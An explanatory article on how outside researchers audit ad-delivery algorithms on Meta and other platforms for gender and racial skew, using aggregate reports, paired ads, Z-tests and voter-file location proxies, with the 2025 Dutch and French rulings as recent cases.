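# Aggregate-only data and the limits of external auditing of platform algorithms

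## What platforms report about an audience and what they keep

Companies such as Meta (which owns Facebook and Instagram), Google and TikTok use algorithms to choose the ads and posts that each user sees. An algorithm audit tests such a system, often for unequal treatment of groups, such as whether women see an ad for a well-paid job as often as men do. The company could check much of this directly because it holds individual records, with one row per person or per viewing. Much of the difficulty of outside auditing arises because outsiders normally get only aggregate statistics, which are counts or shares for groups of people, such as how many women saw an ad.

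Outside auditors have made the most progress with advertising because anyone can buy an ad and get a report on who saw it. In *Auditing for Bias in Ad Delivery Using Inferred Demographic Attributes*, Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2025) call an audit "black-box" if it relies only on features available to any regular advertiser. They report that earlier black-box audits found Meta's system delivered job and housing ads unevenly by gender and race, even when the advertiser had targeted all groups equally. That finding became a starting point for a US Department of Justice lawsuit, which Meta settled in 2022.

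### From upload to auction

The large ad platforms all work in roughly the same way, according to *A Standard for Universal Digital Ad Transparency* by Edelson, Chuang and colleagues. The advertiser uploads a text, image or video with a link, then chooses an audience, which may be as broad as adults in one metropolitan area or as narrow as people interested in dogs. The advertiser also chooses what to pay for (a view, a click or a purchase), when the ad should run and the maximum budget. An automated check, usually with little or no human review, then approves or rejects the ad.

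If the chosen audience has two million people and the budget pays for ten thousand viewings, the platform has to pick which users in that audience see the ad. The part of its system that does this is called the delivery algorithm.

It picks by auction. Each time a user is about to see an ad, the platform compares all the ads whose audience includes that user. On Meta the ad with the highest total value wins, and Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the formula:

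Total value = advertiser bid × estimated action rate + ad quality score

The estimated action rate is the platform's prediction of how likely this user is to do what the advertiser wants, such as click. The quality score is its estimate of how good the ad's text and images are. Google's formula differs, but its *About the Display Network ad auction* also describes a ranking by bids, campaign goals and quality score, so the highest bidder does not automatically win on either platform.

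Suppose a job ad has a bid of $10 and a quality score worth $0.10, and it competes with an ad whose total value is $0.30 for every user. For a user with a predicted 3% chance of clicking, the job ad's total value is 10 × 0.03 + 0.10 = $0.40, so it wins. For a user with a predicted 1% chance, its total value is $0.20, so it loses. The advertiser included both users and bid the same for both. If the platform's model predicts lower click rates for women than for men, women will see the job ad less often without anyone having requested it.

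In practice, the advertiser usually sets a budget and Meta bids for each user on her behalf. Imana and colleagues point out that Meta's machine learning controls every term in the formula and that the advertiser sees none of them.

### What the advertiser gets back

The auditor sees a table of counts. A sample response in Meta's *Ads Insights API*, the documentation for its ad reports, covers one week of April 2025 in three rows: 7,346 clicks from women, 3,788 from men and 79 from people of unknown gender. The auditor can calculate that women made about 66% of the clicks for which Meta knew the gender, but not whether 7,346 different women clicked once each or far fewer clicked repeatedly.

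The same ambiguity affects viewings, which is why ad reports carry two different measures of audience. Impressions are the number of times an ad was on screen, counting repeat showings to the same person. Reach is the number of different accounts that saw it at least once; Meta's *Ad Insights* labels this figure an estimate. Take an ad with five viewers. The platform's individual records might look like this:

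| Viewer | Gender | Age | Times shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Woman | 25–34 | 4 |
| Carla | Woman | 25–34 | 1 |
| Ben | Man | 25–34 | 1 |
| Dan | Man | 35–44 | 1 |
| Eli | Man | 35–44 | 1 |

The advertiser gets only the totals:

| Gender | Impressions | Reach |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 5 | 2 |
| Men | 3 | 3 |

Women account for 62.5% of the impressions but 40% of the reach, so an auditor would conclude that the ad went mostly to women from the impressions but not from the reach. The totals would also be the same if Ana had seen the ad three times and Carla twice.

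The June 2026 version of Meta's *Insights API Breakdowns* lists ways to split the totals, including by age range, gender, country, region, device, position on the page and hour of the day. Meta allows age and gender together but region only on its own, and attributes the limit on combinations to storage constraints. An advertiser can learn how many women saw her ad and how many people in Ohio saw it, but not how many women in Ohio did, unless she runs a separate ad there. Hourly tables give impressions but return zero for reach. Meta describes all the breakdown values as estimates.

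The columns that platforms report also change. According to Meta's *2026 Out-Of-Cycle Changes* (2026), the company replaced Nielsen's map of US media markets with Comscore's on June 22, 2026. Since August 6, some accounts have had to turn on the breakdowns by device, by the viewer's local hour and by number of showings before getting results from them. An auditor repeating an old study may find that a column the study relied on is gone.

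The listed breakdowns do not include race. The advertiser also does not get rows for individual viewers, the predicted action rates, the ads that lost the auction, or a count of the audience members who were online at the time. Meta's field list includes names such as "auction_bid" and "auction_max_competitor_bid" without defining them, but Imana and colleagues state that Meta does not report its bids, or the cost of each user, to the advertiser.

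These omissions make a single report hard to interpret. If fewer women than men saw an ad, the delivery algorithm may have favoured men. But perhaps fewer women were online, or other advertisers were bidding more for them, which would make them more expensive to reach. The table looks the same in every case. Auditors get round this mainly by running paired ads, which are shown to the same audience at the same time so that outside influences affect both alike.

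### Public ad repositories

An advertiser's report covers only their own ads. The main source of information on other advertisers' ads is the ad repository, a searchable public archive. Facebook, Google and Twitter opened the first large ones in 2018, for political ads, after revelations of Russian interference in the 2016 US election. Article 39 of the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU law on transparency, audits and data access, now requires the largest platforms to maintain repositories. The threshold is 45 million monthly users in the EU (Prescott, 2026, *Advertising Transparency Under the EU Digital Services Act*).

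The adopted text of the law, from the Council of the European Union (2022), requires these platforms to publish each ad's content, the person or company behind it, who paid for it if that is someone else, the dates it ran and the main criteria for targeting or excluding groups. Platforms must keep the entry up until a year after the ad was last shown, and it may not contain personal data about the people who saw the ad. The only audience figures the law requires are the total number of people reached and, "where applicable", numbers by member state for the groups that the ad specifically targeted. If an employer targets no particular group, the platform does not have to publish any group counts, even though this is when an auditor would most like to know how the delivery algorithm divided the audience.

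Some platforms give more than this minimum. Meta's *Archived Ad* lists the fields in the company's Ad Library. TikTok's fields come from its binding commitments to the European Commission in December 2025. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission accepted TikTok's commitments on advertising transparency under Digital Services Act* summarises these commitments. RTTNews' *EU Secures TikTok's Commitments on Ad Transparency as per DSA* reported that TikTok had up to 12 months to carry them out, depending on the commitment.

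| Repository | What it counts | How it splits the audience |
|---|---|---|
| Meta, ads shown in the EU or UK | Reach | Age, gender and country |
| Meta, political and issue ads | Impressions and spending, both in ranges | Age, gender and region, as shares of reach |
| TikTok, ads in the EU | Reach | Age, gender and member state |

None of Meta's audience fields apply to an ordinary job ad that runs only in the United States, so an outsider who wants audience numbers has to buy such an ad. For political ads, Meta reports impressions in wide ranges, so an ad with 11,000 impressions falls in the same range as one with 49,000. *Can online political targeting be rendered transparent?* (Mehta and Erickson, 2022) found similar vagueness in the data on 234 Brexit-related campaigns from the two weeks before the 2019 European elections. The demographic figures suggested, at a coarse level, that advertisers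 had aimed messages at narrow groups, but the library obscured the details of spending, reach and targeting that a regulator would need.

NetLab UFRJ, a research laboratory at the Federal University of Rio de Janeiro, assessed 15 platforms in the EU, the UK and Brazil and found gaps in the ad data of several. Google's downloadable data lacks the ads' content and any demographic breakdown, and users must know an advertiser's name to search it. LinkedIn's data also leaves out the content and gives targeting criteria only for ads shown in the EU. Reddit, Telegram and Discord had no structured ad data. X and Snapchat had EU ad repositories, but these returned nothing when the laboratory tried them.

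The European Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025, partly over its ad repository (Pingen, *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*, 2026). In July 2026 the Commission accepted a plan that gives X six months to improve the repository's search, publish more about each ad and add automated access (European Commission, *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act*, 2026). The board of national regulators had judged the plan insufficient.

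### Posts, company reports and research datasets

Outsiders cannot buy an equivalent of the advertiser's report for unpaid posts. A post's public counters show total likes, comments and often views, with no split by age or gender. The owner of a Facebook page gets somewhat more, including a reach figure. Jain (2026) announced in *Introducing Graph API v25.0 and Marketing API v25.0* that Meta planned to replace the reach figure by the end of June 2026 with a "viewers" metric that works the same way on Facebook and Instagram.

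Collecting posts and their counters in bulk is easy on some platforms and hard on others. NetLab UFRJ rated YouTube and Bluesky best. X charged $200 to $5,000 a month for access in 2025. Meta lets approved researchers run programs on Facebook and Instagram posts only inside a controlled environment, and they may not take the structured data out.

Article 42 of the DSA requires the largest platforms to publish a transparency report at least every six months. Each report must include the number and language skills of the platform's content moderators, the accuracy of its automated moderation in each language, and its average monthly users in each member state. This information helps people who study moderation, but the reports contain nothing on which groups saw which posts or ads.

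Companies have also prepared datasets for researchers, but these do not always contain individual records. A dataset on election ads that Meta (2021) described gives impressions in the same wide ranges as the public ad library and breaks the audience down into shares by age and gender.

### External auditors and paid reviewers

An external auditor here means someone outside the company who tests its system without the company choosing the test or its result. This includes academics and journalists who buy ads and study the reports, but generally not firms that a company pays to review its compliance, even honest and competent ones.

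The consultancy Guidehouse reviews Meta's compliance with the 2022 settlement. Meta proposed Guidehouse for the role and pays it, with the consent of the Department of Justice. These ties may reduce its independence, but Imana and colleagues found that they have not given it privileged access to Meta's internal data. The researchers found that Guidehouse checks calculations on aggregate figures that Meta supplies and runs no test ads of its own.

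Article 37 of the DSA makes the largest platforms pay for an independent audit every year, forbids fees that depend on the result, and entitles the auditor to "all relevant data and premises". On paper, an auditor could therefore look at individual records, which no ad buyer can. But the platform still pays the auditor, and it may remove confidential material from the published version of the auditor's report.

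### Why companies withhold the records

Companies give two main reasons for withholding data, user privacy and trade secrets. Mehta and Erickson recount that Facebook cut back legitimate researchers' access after it emerged in 2018 that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had used data from about 50 million Facebook profiles for political campaigning. The trade-secret argument is broader, because companies have also used it against releasing aggregate figures. Amazon told the EU courts that an Article 39 repository would reveal its own and its advertisers' most effective strategies to competitors and drive sellers away. The owners of two pornography sites made similar claims about losing advertisers. The European Court of Justice refused all three companies interim relief. According to Prescott, they had not shown that the harm was likely or irreparable, and Amazon earned only 7% of its revenue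 from advertising.

Auditors mostly accept that nobody should publish a list of who saw what, but they argue that privacy justifies withholding only part of the data that platforms keep to themselves. The average bids that Meta placed for women and for men don't identify anyone, and neither does a count of impressions by race, provided the groups are large enough. For small groups, platforms can suppress the count or add random noise. Edelson and colleagues add that secrecy does more harm online than it did in broadcasting, because anyone could watch a television ad and object to it, whereas a platform shows an online ad to one user at a time and a regulator may never see it.

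Meta publishes reach by age and gender for all ads in the EU and the UK, but only for political and issue ads in Brazil. NetLab UFRJ concludes from such differences that companies are technically able to publish this data but do so selectively, mostly where the law requires it.

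## Detecting skewed delivery by comparing two ads

One ad's report doesn't show why the ad reached fewer women than men, so external auditors run two ads at the same time and compare their audiences.

### Why one ad's breakdown proves little

*Algorithmic Bias?* (Lambrecht and Tucker, 2019) describes a Facebook ad that read "Information about STEM careers" (science, technology, engineering and maths). Lambrecht and Tucker ran it with a small careers website in 191 countries, targeting men and women over 18. Facebook showed it about 2.5 million times to men and 2.0 million times to women, so women got 44% of the impressions. The gap was widest among people aged 35 to 44, with men getting 45% more impressions than women.

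Lambrecht and Tucker looked for signs that the algorithm had learned to associate science careers with men and found none. Women who saw the ad clicked on it more often than men did (0.167% of impressions against 0.131%). Industry surveys and Facebook's own figures indicated that women used the site more than men, so there were plenty of women to show the ad to. The size of the delivery gap also had no clear link to women's education or employment in each country.

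They attribute the skew to the higher price of showing ads to women. The careers website set the same maximum bid per click for everyone, at first $0.20. Facebook's suggested bids were higher on average for women than for men, and the difference was largest in the age group where the ad was furthest from an even split. Marketing research suggests that women control most household spending, so shops compete for their attention. Figures from an online retailer also showed that women who clicked on an ad were more likely than men to buy something. With its low bid, the careers website would therefore lose many of the auctions for women. It paid about $0.12 a click for both sexes, which fits this account because it won only the auctions that were cheap enough.

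This is plausible but unproven. Facebook does not explain how it calculates suggested bids, and the click rates cover only the women whom Facebook selected. If it selected women with unusually high predicted click rates and applied a looser standard to men, the average woman in the audience may have been less likely to click than the average man. In that case, a prediction based on gender could still have caused part of the gap. Someone with individual records could check this by comparing the predictions for women and men, including those who never saw the ad.

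An ad's budget can affect the gender balance of its audience. In *Discrimination through optimization*, Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019) ran identical ads on Facebook with daily budgets from $1 to $50. The audience was over 55% men at very low budgets and under 45% men at high ones. An auditor who bought only one of these ads could have concluded that Facebook favoured men or that it favoured women, depending on her budget.

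### The paired-ads design

In their 2025 paper, Imana and colleagues credit Ali and colleagues with the design that auditors now use. They call it the only known way to separate the delivery algorithm's role from market effects and from differences in who is online. It works like this:

1. Choose one audience for both ads. It can be everyone in a country or an uploaded list of names or phone numbers.
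2. Choose two ads that differ in the feature under test, such as the job on offer, and predict which one a biased algorithm would show to more women.
3. Give both ads the same budget, objective and bidding method, and start them at the same time.
4. Stop them together and download the number of women and men who saw each one, leaving out people of unknown gender. In Ali and colleagues' experiments these were at most 1% of the audience.
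5. Compare the share of women in the two audiences.

If more men than women are online on the day of the test, and women cost more to reach, both factors lower the share of women in each ad's audience. If the platform ignored the content of the ads, the two audiences would still have about the same share of women, though not necessarily 50%. The auditor never learns how many women were online, but she doesn't need to, because the number is the same for both ads.

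The skew, D, is the difference between the two shares:

D = s₁ − s₂

Here s₁ is the share of women among people who saw the first ad and s₂ the share among people who saw the second. Some difference will arise by chance, so auditors use a standard test for comparing two proportions, the Z-test:

Z = D / √( s(1 − s)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂) )

Here s is the share of women in both audiences combined, and n₁ and n₂ are the audience sizes. The denominator is the standard error, roughly the gap that chance alone would typically produce. If Z is above 1.96 or below −1.96, two ads that the platform treated alike would show a gap that large less than 5% of the time.

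If two ads reach 2,000 people each, and their audiences are 52% and 45% women, D is 0.07 and the combined share is 48.5%. The standard error is √(0.485 × 0.515 × (1/2000 + 1/2000)), or about 0.0158, so Z is about 4.4 and the gap is very unlikely to be due to chance. If the ads had reached only 200 people each, the same D would give a Z of 1.4, which could easily be due to chance. With 2,000 viewers each, the smallest gap that passes the test is about three percentage points.

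The test assumes that each viewer is a separate draw, so it matters whether an auditor uses reach or impressions. If each of those 2,000 people saw the ad twice, an auditor who entered 4,000 impressions per ad into the formula would get a Z of 6.3 from the same people. Ali and colleagues used reach, but some later audits have used impressions, which can make a result look more certain than it is.

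### Job and housing ads on Facebook

Ali and colleagues spent more than $8,500 on hundreds of ads. For their main test they advertised eleven kinds of job, from lawyer to janitor, and made five versions of each ad with different people, or nobody, in the picture. All the ads had the same audience and bidding strategy, and Facebook ran them for 24 hours with the aim of getting clicks.

In the most extreme cases, men made up 90% of the audience for lumber job ads and 15% of the audience for supermarket cashier job ads, a D of 0.75. The audience for taxi driver job ads was 75% Black, and the audience for lumber job ads was 72% white, with race inferred from viewers' locations. Competition from other advertisers cannot explain these gaps, because any user eligible for one ad was eligible for all of them, and the ads faced the same competition for that user.

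Eleven jobs make 55 pairs, and comparing that many may produce a "significant" gap by chance. Ali and colleagues therefore divided their 1% significance threshold by 55. Most of the gaps were still significant.

Their housing ads show why the auditor needs a second ad. The researchers uploaded a list with equal numbers of Black and white voters, and some of the housing ads reached an audience that was over 72% Black. On its own this would look like strong skew, but a plain ad that linked to google.com ran at the same time and had a similar audience, perhaps because more of the Black voters on the list had Facebook accounts or were online that day. Compared with the plain ad, an ad for cheap houses stood out, even though its audience was 51% Black and looked almost perfectly balanced.

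### Predictions and clicks

A difference in who sees two ads can come from the platform's predictions before anyone has seen them, or from users' reactions once they are running. If men click on a lumber ad in the first hour and women do not, the algorithm may then show it to more men. The final counts look the same whether predictions or reactions caused the difference.

Ali and colleagues tried to separate the two with ads unrelated to jobs. A bodybuilding ad reached an audience that was over 75% men, and a cosmetics ad reached one that was over 90% women. The skew was there from the start. After six and a half hours, they swapped the ads' pictures. Within an hour the gender proportions had reversed, although the click rates of men and women had not changed significantly.

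Researchers ran Facebook ads using five pictures that would stereotypically interest men and five that would stereotypically interest women, all made 98% transparent. Users saw a white square, but software could still detect the picture in the image file. When the ads targeted all US adults, the audience was about 60% men for the "male" pictures and 45% men for the "female" ones, a statistically significant difference (Z above 10). Users could not have caused this difference by reacting to the pictures, because they couldn't see them. Facebook probably classified each image automatically and used the result to choose viewers.

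So predictions alone can skew delivery, but the experiment doesn't show where those predictions came from. A model that shows gym pictures to men may have learned to do so from years of real clicks, and only Facebook can examine those clicks. It's also unclear how much of the gap between the lumber and cashier ads came from predictions and how much came from clicks during the 24 hours. To find out, an auditor would need each user's predicted click rate before the ads started and a record of what that user then did.

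### Jobs with equal qualifications

If more men than women in the audience are qualified for lumber work, a platform could also defend the lumber result by arguing that its algorithm merely found the qualified people. Title VII, the US law against employment discrimination, lets advertisers favour people with the qualifications a job requires.

Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2021), in *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads*, paired ads for jobs that need similar qualifications but have workforces with different gender makeups. Domino's and Instacart both need people who can deliver food, for example, but nearly all of Domino's drivers are men. An algorithm that used only qualifications would show both ads to about the same share of women, while one that had learned from who does each job now would show the Instacart ad to a larger share of women.

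| Job | Employer with fewer women | Employer with more women |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery driver | Domino's (2% of drivers) | Instacart (over 50% of drivers) |
| Software engineer | Nvidia (19% of all staff) | Netflix (35% of technical staff) |
| Sales associate | Leith Automotive (17.9% in car dealerships generally) | Reeds Jewelers (62% in jewellery shops generally) |

The researchers ran each pair of ads three times each on Facebook and LinkedIn in February 2021, using different lists of North Carolina voters with roughly equal numbers of men and women. On Facebook, the skew was significant in all nine runs. For drivers and engineers, it was in the same direction as the gender skew in the workforce, and for sales jobs Z was 11 or more every time. On LinkedIn, the skew was significant in only one of nine runs, with a Z of 2.15. Nine tests at the 5% level have about a 37% chance of producing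 at least one false alarm, so that one result is weak evidence of skew.

LinkedIn's delivery may still have been skewed. LinkedIn does not report gender, so Imana and colleagues inferred it from viewers' counties, but in one run LinkedIn withheld the county for more than 40% of the driver ads' impressions. That left 474 usable impressions for Domino's and 426 for Instacart. Women accounted for 49% of the Domino's impressions and 54% of the Instacart impressions. This five-point gap is in the predicted direction, but its Z is only 1.6, and with so few impressions a gap has to be about 6.5 points to pass the test. The audit would almost certainly have detected a skew of 20 points on LinkedIn, but it could easily have missed one of three or four.

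Facebook could also say that it had only done what the advertiser requested, because the researchers had chosen the "conversion" objective, which asks the platform to find people likely to act on the ad. They repeated the Facebook runs with the "reach" objective, which asks the platform to show the ad to as many people as possible. The gaps shrank but remained significant in at least two of the three runs for each job, so asking for applicants may have increased the skew but did not create it.

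### The Dutch and French decisions of 2025

These audits describe Facebook in 2019 and 2021. Meta has since changed how it delivers housing, job and credit ads in the United States under its 2022 settlement, so the figures may no longer hold there. Two recent papers build on the paired design, but neither measured live job ads again. Imana and colleagues (2025) tested a statistical correction on simulated ads. Solarova, Jakubcik and colleagues (2026), in *The DSA's Blind Spot*, paired users instead of ads. They set up three pairs of TikTok accounts, each with a simulated teenager and a simulated adult who had the same interests, and classified 7,095 videos that TikTok recommended over ten days. They found no sign that ads bought through TikTok were matched to the teenagers' interests, but they did find signs of matching in promotional posts by influencers and brands.

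The newest official findings on job ads come from Europe and rely on the same kind of gender breakdown that any advertiser can download. In 2022 and 2023, the campaign group Global Witness ran real job ads on Facebook in the Netherlands, France, India, Ireland, the United Kingdom and South Africa, according to the US broadcaster KVIA. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU CSOs file 4 complaints against Meta for alleged gender discrimination* records that the audience figures came from Ad Manager, Facebook's tool for advertisers.

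MediaLaws' *Impact of Meta's policy changes on gender-based discrimination in its advertising model* reports that men saw 90.9% of the ads for typically male jobs such as mechanic, and women saw 78.6% of the ads for typically female jobs such as preschool teacher. If these are audience shares, the share of men differed by about 70 points between the two kinds of job, close to the largest gap that Ali and colleagues had found.

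On 18 February 2025 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights decided that Meta's Irish subsidiary, which runs Facebook's ads in Europe, had indirectly discriminated by gender in showing job ads to Dutch users. Indirect discrimination means that a practice looks neutral but puts one group at a disadvantage. According to the complainants' lawyers in Prakken d'Oliveira's *The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights rules that Meta's algorithm engages in prohibited indirect gender discrimination*, Global Witness's research was enough to establish a presumption of discrimination, which Meta failed to refute. The Institute also held that Meta has a duty to monitor its algorithm for stereotyping and take measures against it.

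The shift in the burden of proof matters to anyone who has only aggregate data. Global Witness could not show what happened inside the algorithm, and under this reasoning it did not have to. Once the breakdowns made discrimination plausible, Meta, which holds the individual records, had to supply an innocent explanation. According to MediaLaws, Meta accepted that gender data can be part of the algorithm and did not refute the claim that this could promote stereotyping.

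France's Défenseur des droits, an independent rights watchdog, reached a similar conclusion on 10 October 2025. Reuters' *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm* (2025) reported that it found Meta's system treats Facebook users differently because of their gender, and that it considered this indirect discrimination. The watchdog recommended that Meta's Irish and French companies ensure that job ads don't discriminate, and gave them three months to report what they would do, according to NDTV's *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm*. A Meta spokesperson replied, "We disagree with this decision and are assessing our options."

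Meta has made two more substantial arguments on other occasions. In a statement that MediaLaws quotes, it said that it does not allow advertisers to target job ads by gender. This does not address the skew, which arises after the advertiser has chosen the audience. In reply to an earlier British complaint by Global Witness, a Facebook spokesperson said that the system tries to show people the ads that will interest them most.

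The argument about interest is harder to dismiss, since more men than women may want to be mechanics. Even the 2021 audit controlled for qualifications but not for interest, and women may have liked the Instacart ad more. But an accurate prediction about women in general can still keep a particular woman who wants to be a mechanic from seeing a vacancy that she could have found in a newspaper by turning to the right page. Ali and colleagues point out that neither she nor the employer would know.

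Both decisions rely on ads from 2022 and 2023, so they do not establish how Meta delivers job ads in Europe today.

### What a pair of ads can miss

Because D is a difference, skew that affects both ads equally cancels out. If a platform shows every job ad mainly to men, the ads for drivers at Domino's and at Instacart might both reach an audience that is 30% women. D would then be zero, and the platform would pass the test. A third ad for something other than a job, like the link to google.com in the housing experiment, could reveal the problem. But that ad would also differ in its text, picture and destination, so the auditor could not tell which difference had changed the audience.

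For similar reasons, the auditor cannot tell from a large D which of the two ads went to an unusual audience. If one ad's audience is 52% women and the other's 45%, the platform may have steered the first towards women, the second towards men, or both. To find out, the auditor would need the share of women among the eligible users who were online, which only the platform knows.

Price differences can still affect the comparison. Suppose that an ad needs a total value of $0.35 to win the auction for a woman and $0.25 to win the auction for a man. One ad has a total value of $0.40 for every user, and the other has only $0.30, perhaps because its picture is dull. The first ad wins the auctions for both women and men, while the second wins only those for men. D is large even though neither ad's value depends on the user's gender. In Ali and colleagues' budget experiment, price effects moved the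 share of men by about ten percentage points. An effect of that size could not explain the 75-point gap between the ads for lumber and cashier jobs, but it might explain a gap of seven points. Repeating the test with a larger budget for the weaker ad would help to rule out a price effect.

The most important question for job seekers is whether a qualified woman is as likely to see the ad as an equally qualified man. Imana and colleagues say they cannot test this directly because they have no access to users' profiles, interests or browsing. Choosing two jobs with similar requirements keeps qualifications from distorting the comparison, but it does not show how often qualified women or men saw the ads.

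The results also apply only to the ads that the auditor bought. Ali and colleagues report that their lumber ads went mostly to white men, but caution that other people's lumber ads may not. Covering more jobs, places and dates costs money. The 2021 audit cost close to $5,000 in ads and took several months of research, and a study of political ads on Facebook cost up to $13,000. The auditor also needs fresh audiences for repeat runs, since a platform may learn from the first run who is likely to respond.

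The auditor also needs the platform to accept her ads. Lambrecht and Tucker tried to run separate campaigns for men and women so that both would see their careers ad equally often. Facebook rejected the campaigns because US law forbids aiming a job ad at one gender.

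## Measuring delivery by race when the platform does not report race

Global Witness and other auditors could compare ad delivery to women and men because Meta reports an ad's audience by gender. Meta does not report race or let advertisers target by it. In 2019 Ali and colleagues worked around this by building their audience so that a viewer's location indicated their race, and later audits of Meta have copied the method.

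### Reading race from region

The auditor starts with a voter file, the official list of registered voters, from a state that records their race. Meta lets advertisers upload a list of names, emails and home addresses, which it matches to user accounts. Meta also reports how many people an ad reached in each media market, a region based on local television coverage. If the auditor uploads only Black voters from around Raleigh and only white voters from around Charlotte, people who see the ad in Raleigh are presumably Black and those who see it in Charlotte are presumably white.

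Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2024), in *Auditing for Racial Discrimination in the Delivery of Education Ads*, divided North Carolina's voters into two groups of markets. Each of their audiences had 15,000 Black voters from one group and 15,000 white voters from the other. They print part of a sample report from Meta:

| Media market | Group | Reach |
|---|---|---|
| Raleigh-Durham | 1 | 712 |
| Greenville-Spartanburg | 1 | 256 |
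| Wilmington | 1 | 178 |
| Charlotte | 2 | 562 |
| Greensboro | 2 | 386 |
| Greenville-New Bern | 2 | 229 |

If the Black voters came from group 1, the ad reached 1,146 Black people and 1,177 white people in these markets, so its audience was 49.3% Black. If they came from group 2, the same report means the audience was 50.7% Black.

### Why the auditor swaps the regions

The Black people and the white people in such an audience live in separate places, so a difference between places looks the same as a difference between races. If Facebook is more popular around Raleigh, or ads are cheaper there, an ad will seem to favour whichever race the auditor took from Raleigh.

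Paired ads remove this problem as long as the regional difference affects both ads equally. But if one ad is for a college that is better known in Charlotte, the algorithm may show that ad to more people there, whatever their race. The auditor would then measure a racial skew that doesn't exist.

To check for this, she runs the same pair of ads again with a "flipped" audience, taking the Black voters from the white voters' old markets and vice versa. If the effects of race and region simply add up, the two measured skews are:

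D (original) = race effect + region effect

D (flipped) = race effect − region effect

If the skews were 0.10 and 0.04, their average would suggest a race effect of 0.07, and half their difference would suggest a region effect of 0.03. Skews of 0.05 and −0.05 average to zero, which would suggest that region explained all of the skew. Imana and colleagues ran each pair of ads on both versions of the audience but did not average the runs in this way.

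They also tried the method with whole states, first taking Black voters from Florida and white voters from North Carolina, then the reverse. In one of these experiments, the audience for a for-profit college's ad was about 52% Black in the first run and 70% in the reversed run. The researchers suspected that people in the two states use the platform differently, but only Meta has the data to confirm this. The variation did not change their conclusions, which rested on paired ads.

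Flipping, or repeating the test with the regions for each racial group swapped, doubles the cost of an audit. Imana and colleagues left it out of their 2025 experiments on Meta's system for balancing the audiences of housing ads, partly because the earlier study had found similar results in both directions. Omitting it is reasonable when comparing the same ad with the system on and off, but regional differences could still distort the measured racial breakdown of any single ad.

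### People who move and names that don't match

Some people see the ad while away from home. If they are outside all the chosen markets, the auditor discards those views because she cannot tell the viewers' race. If a Black voter from Raleigh is visiting Charlotte, or has moved there since registering, the auditor counts her as white and cannot detect the mistake. Such mistakes tend to make a real skew look smaller.

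The uploaded list also differs from the audience that Meta can reach, since some voters have no account or registered with details that Meta cannot match. In the 2025 experiments, each list had 30,000 North Carolina voters, split equally among Black men, Black women, white men and white women. Imana and colleagues uploaded each group separately and asked Meta how many accounts it had matched. On average, the matched audience was about 43% Black and 57% white, and 45% male and 55% female.

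This explains why the ads' audiences averaged 42% Black with Meta's balancing system on, which was eight percentage points below the uploaded list but only one point below the matched accounts. In the 2019 housing experiment, an evenly split list had produced the opposite imbalance.

Even the 43% is an estimate, because Meta gives audience sizes only as ranges, for privacy reasons, and the researchers used the midpoints. If Meta reports 4,000 to 5,000 matched Black voters and 5,500 to 6,500 matched white voters, the midpoints give a share of 43% Black, but the true share could be anywhere from 38% to 48%. This uncertainty matters little when an auditor compares two ads with the same audience, but much more when the auditor wants to say whether one ad reached its fair share of Black users.

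### For-profit and public colleges

The 2024 study tested whether Meta's algorithm showed for-profit college ads to more Black people than public college ads. Critics have accused for-profit colleges of aiming their marketing at racial minorities, and studies have linked these colleges to higher loan default rates and lower earnings. In 2022 federal data, Black students made up 25% of students at for-profit colleges and 14% at public ones. An algorithm that had learned from past recruitment might reproduce this difference even if an advertiser targeted both races equally.

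Imana and colleagues looked for colleges that would seem like similar opportunities to someone seeing the ads. They chose four-year colleges that offered part-time online degrees and accepted roughly half or more of their applicants. The colleges also had to have at least 5,000 students and already be advertising on Meta, so that its algorithm would have data on them. Three for-profit and nine public colleges qualified, from which the researchers made three pairs:

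| For-profit college | Black students | Public college | Black students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strayer University | 79% | Colorado State University | 7% |
| American InterContinental University | 29% | Fort Hays State University | 2% |
| Monroe College | 42% | Arizona State University | 7% |

They ran the ads between April 2023 and April 2024, each for 24 hours with a budget of $50, and asked Meta to maximise visits to the college's website. At first they used neutral ads, with a logo or a picture of the campus, no faces, and the same headline apart from the college's name. They measured reach, and each ad reached at least 1,500 people. Because they had predicted the direction of the skew, they used a one-sided Z-test, in which the threshold for significance is 1.64 instead of 1.96.

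Three pairs of colleges, each tested with two versions of the audience, made six experiments. In all six, the for-profit college's ad had a larger share of Black viewers. The skew was significant in every experiment except the flipped run for American InterContinental and Fort Hays State, and the results held after a correction for multiple tests. For Strayer and Colorado State, the skew in the flipped run was seven percentage points. With 1,500 viewers per ad, that would give a Z of about 3.8, which is unlikely to arise by chance.

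The researchers then used pictures from the colleges' own ads. The for-profit colleges more often showed Black people in their ads and the public colleges more often showed white people, so the researchers picked one typical ad of each kind. The skew was now significant for all three pairs, and it rose to 0.11 for Strayer and Colorado State. If each ad had only 1,500 viewers, a four-point increase in one pair could easily be due to chance. But the skew also grew for the other two pairs, which makes a real effect more likely.

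The last test used ads for DeVry, Grand Canyon and Keiser, three private universities that had faced legal scrutiny over their marketing or recruitment. Each ad's audience had a higher proportion of Black people than the audience for the matching public university's ad, and two of the three differences were significant. DeVry's audience was 52% Black, compared with 44% for Colorado State.

These skews are much smaller than the gap between the lumber and cashier ads of 2019, but the colleges were much more alike than those jobs. It's harder to say what caused the skews, because the colleges differ in reputation as well as in the race of their students, and Black users may have been more familiar with Strayer or more interested in it. Imana and colleagues tried to limit this problem by avoiding elite colleges and choosing people at random from a state with no particular tie to the colleges,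 but they could not see what individual users knew or wanted. They argue that under the doctrine of disparate impact, which is based on outcomes, Meta would have to justify the difference whatever its cause.

### Where the voter files run out

Most states' voter files don't include race. WhoWhatWhy's *Asking Voters About Race* lists eight states that ask for race or ethnicity on their registration forms: Alabama, Florida, Georgia, Louisiana, North Carolina, Pennsylvania, South Carolina and Tennessee. According to USAFacts' *Voter lists*, nine states kept this information on file as of 2023. Even in states that record race, the file may be too expensive. Alabama's cost about $35,000 (Southern Poverty Law Center, 2020), several times what the researchers spent on ads for the 2021 job audit. North Carolina offers its file for download, which helps explain why so many audits use it.

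The results therefore describe registered voters in a few, mostly southern, states. They leave out teenagers, non-citizens and anyone else who isn't on the rolls.

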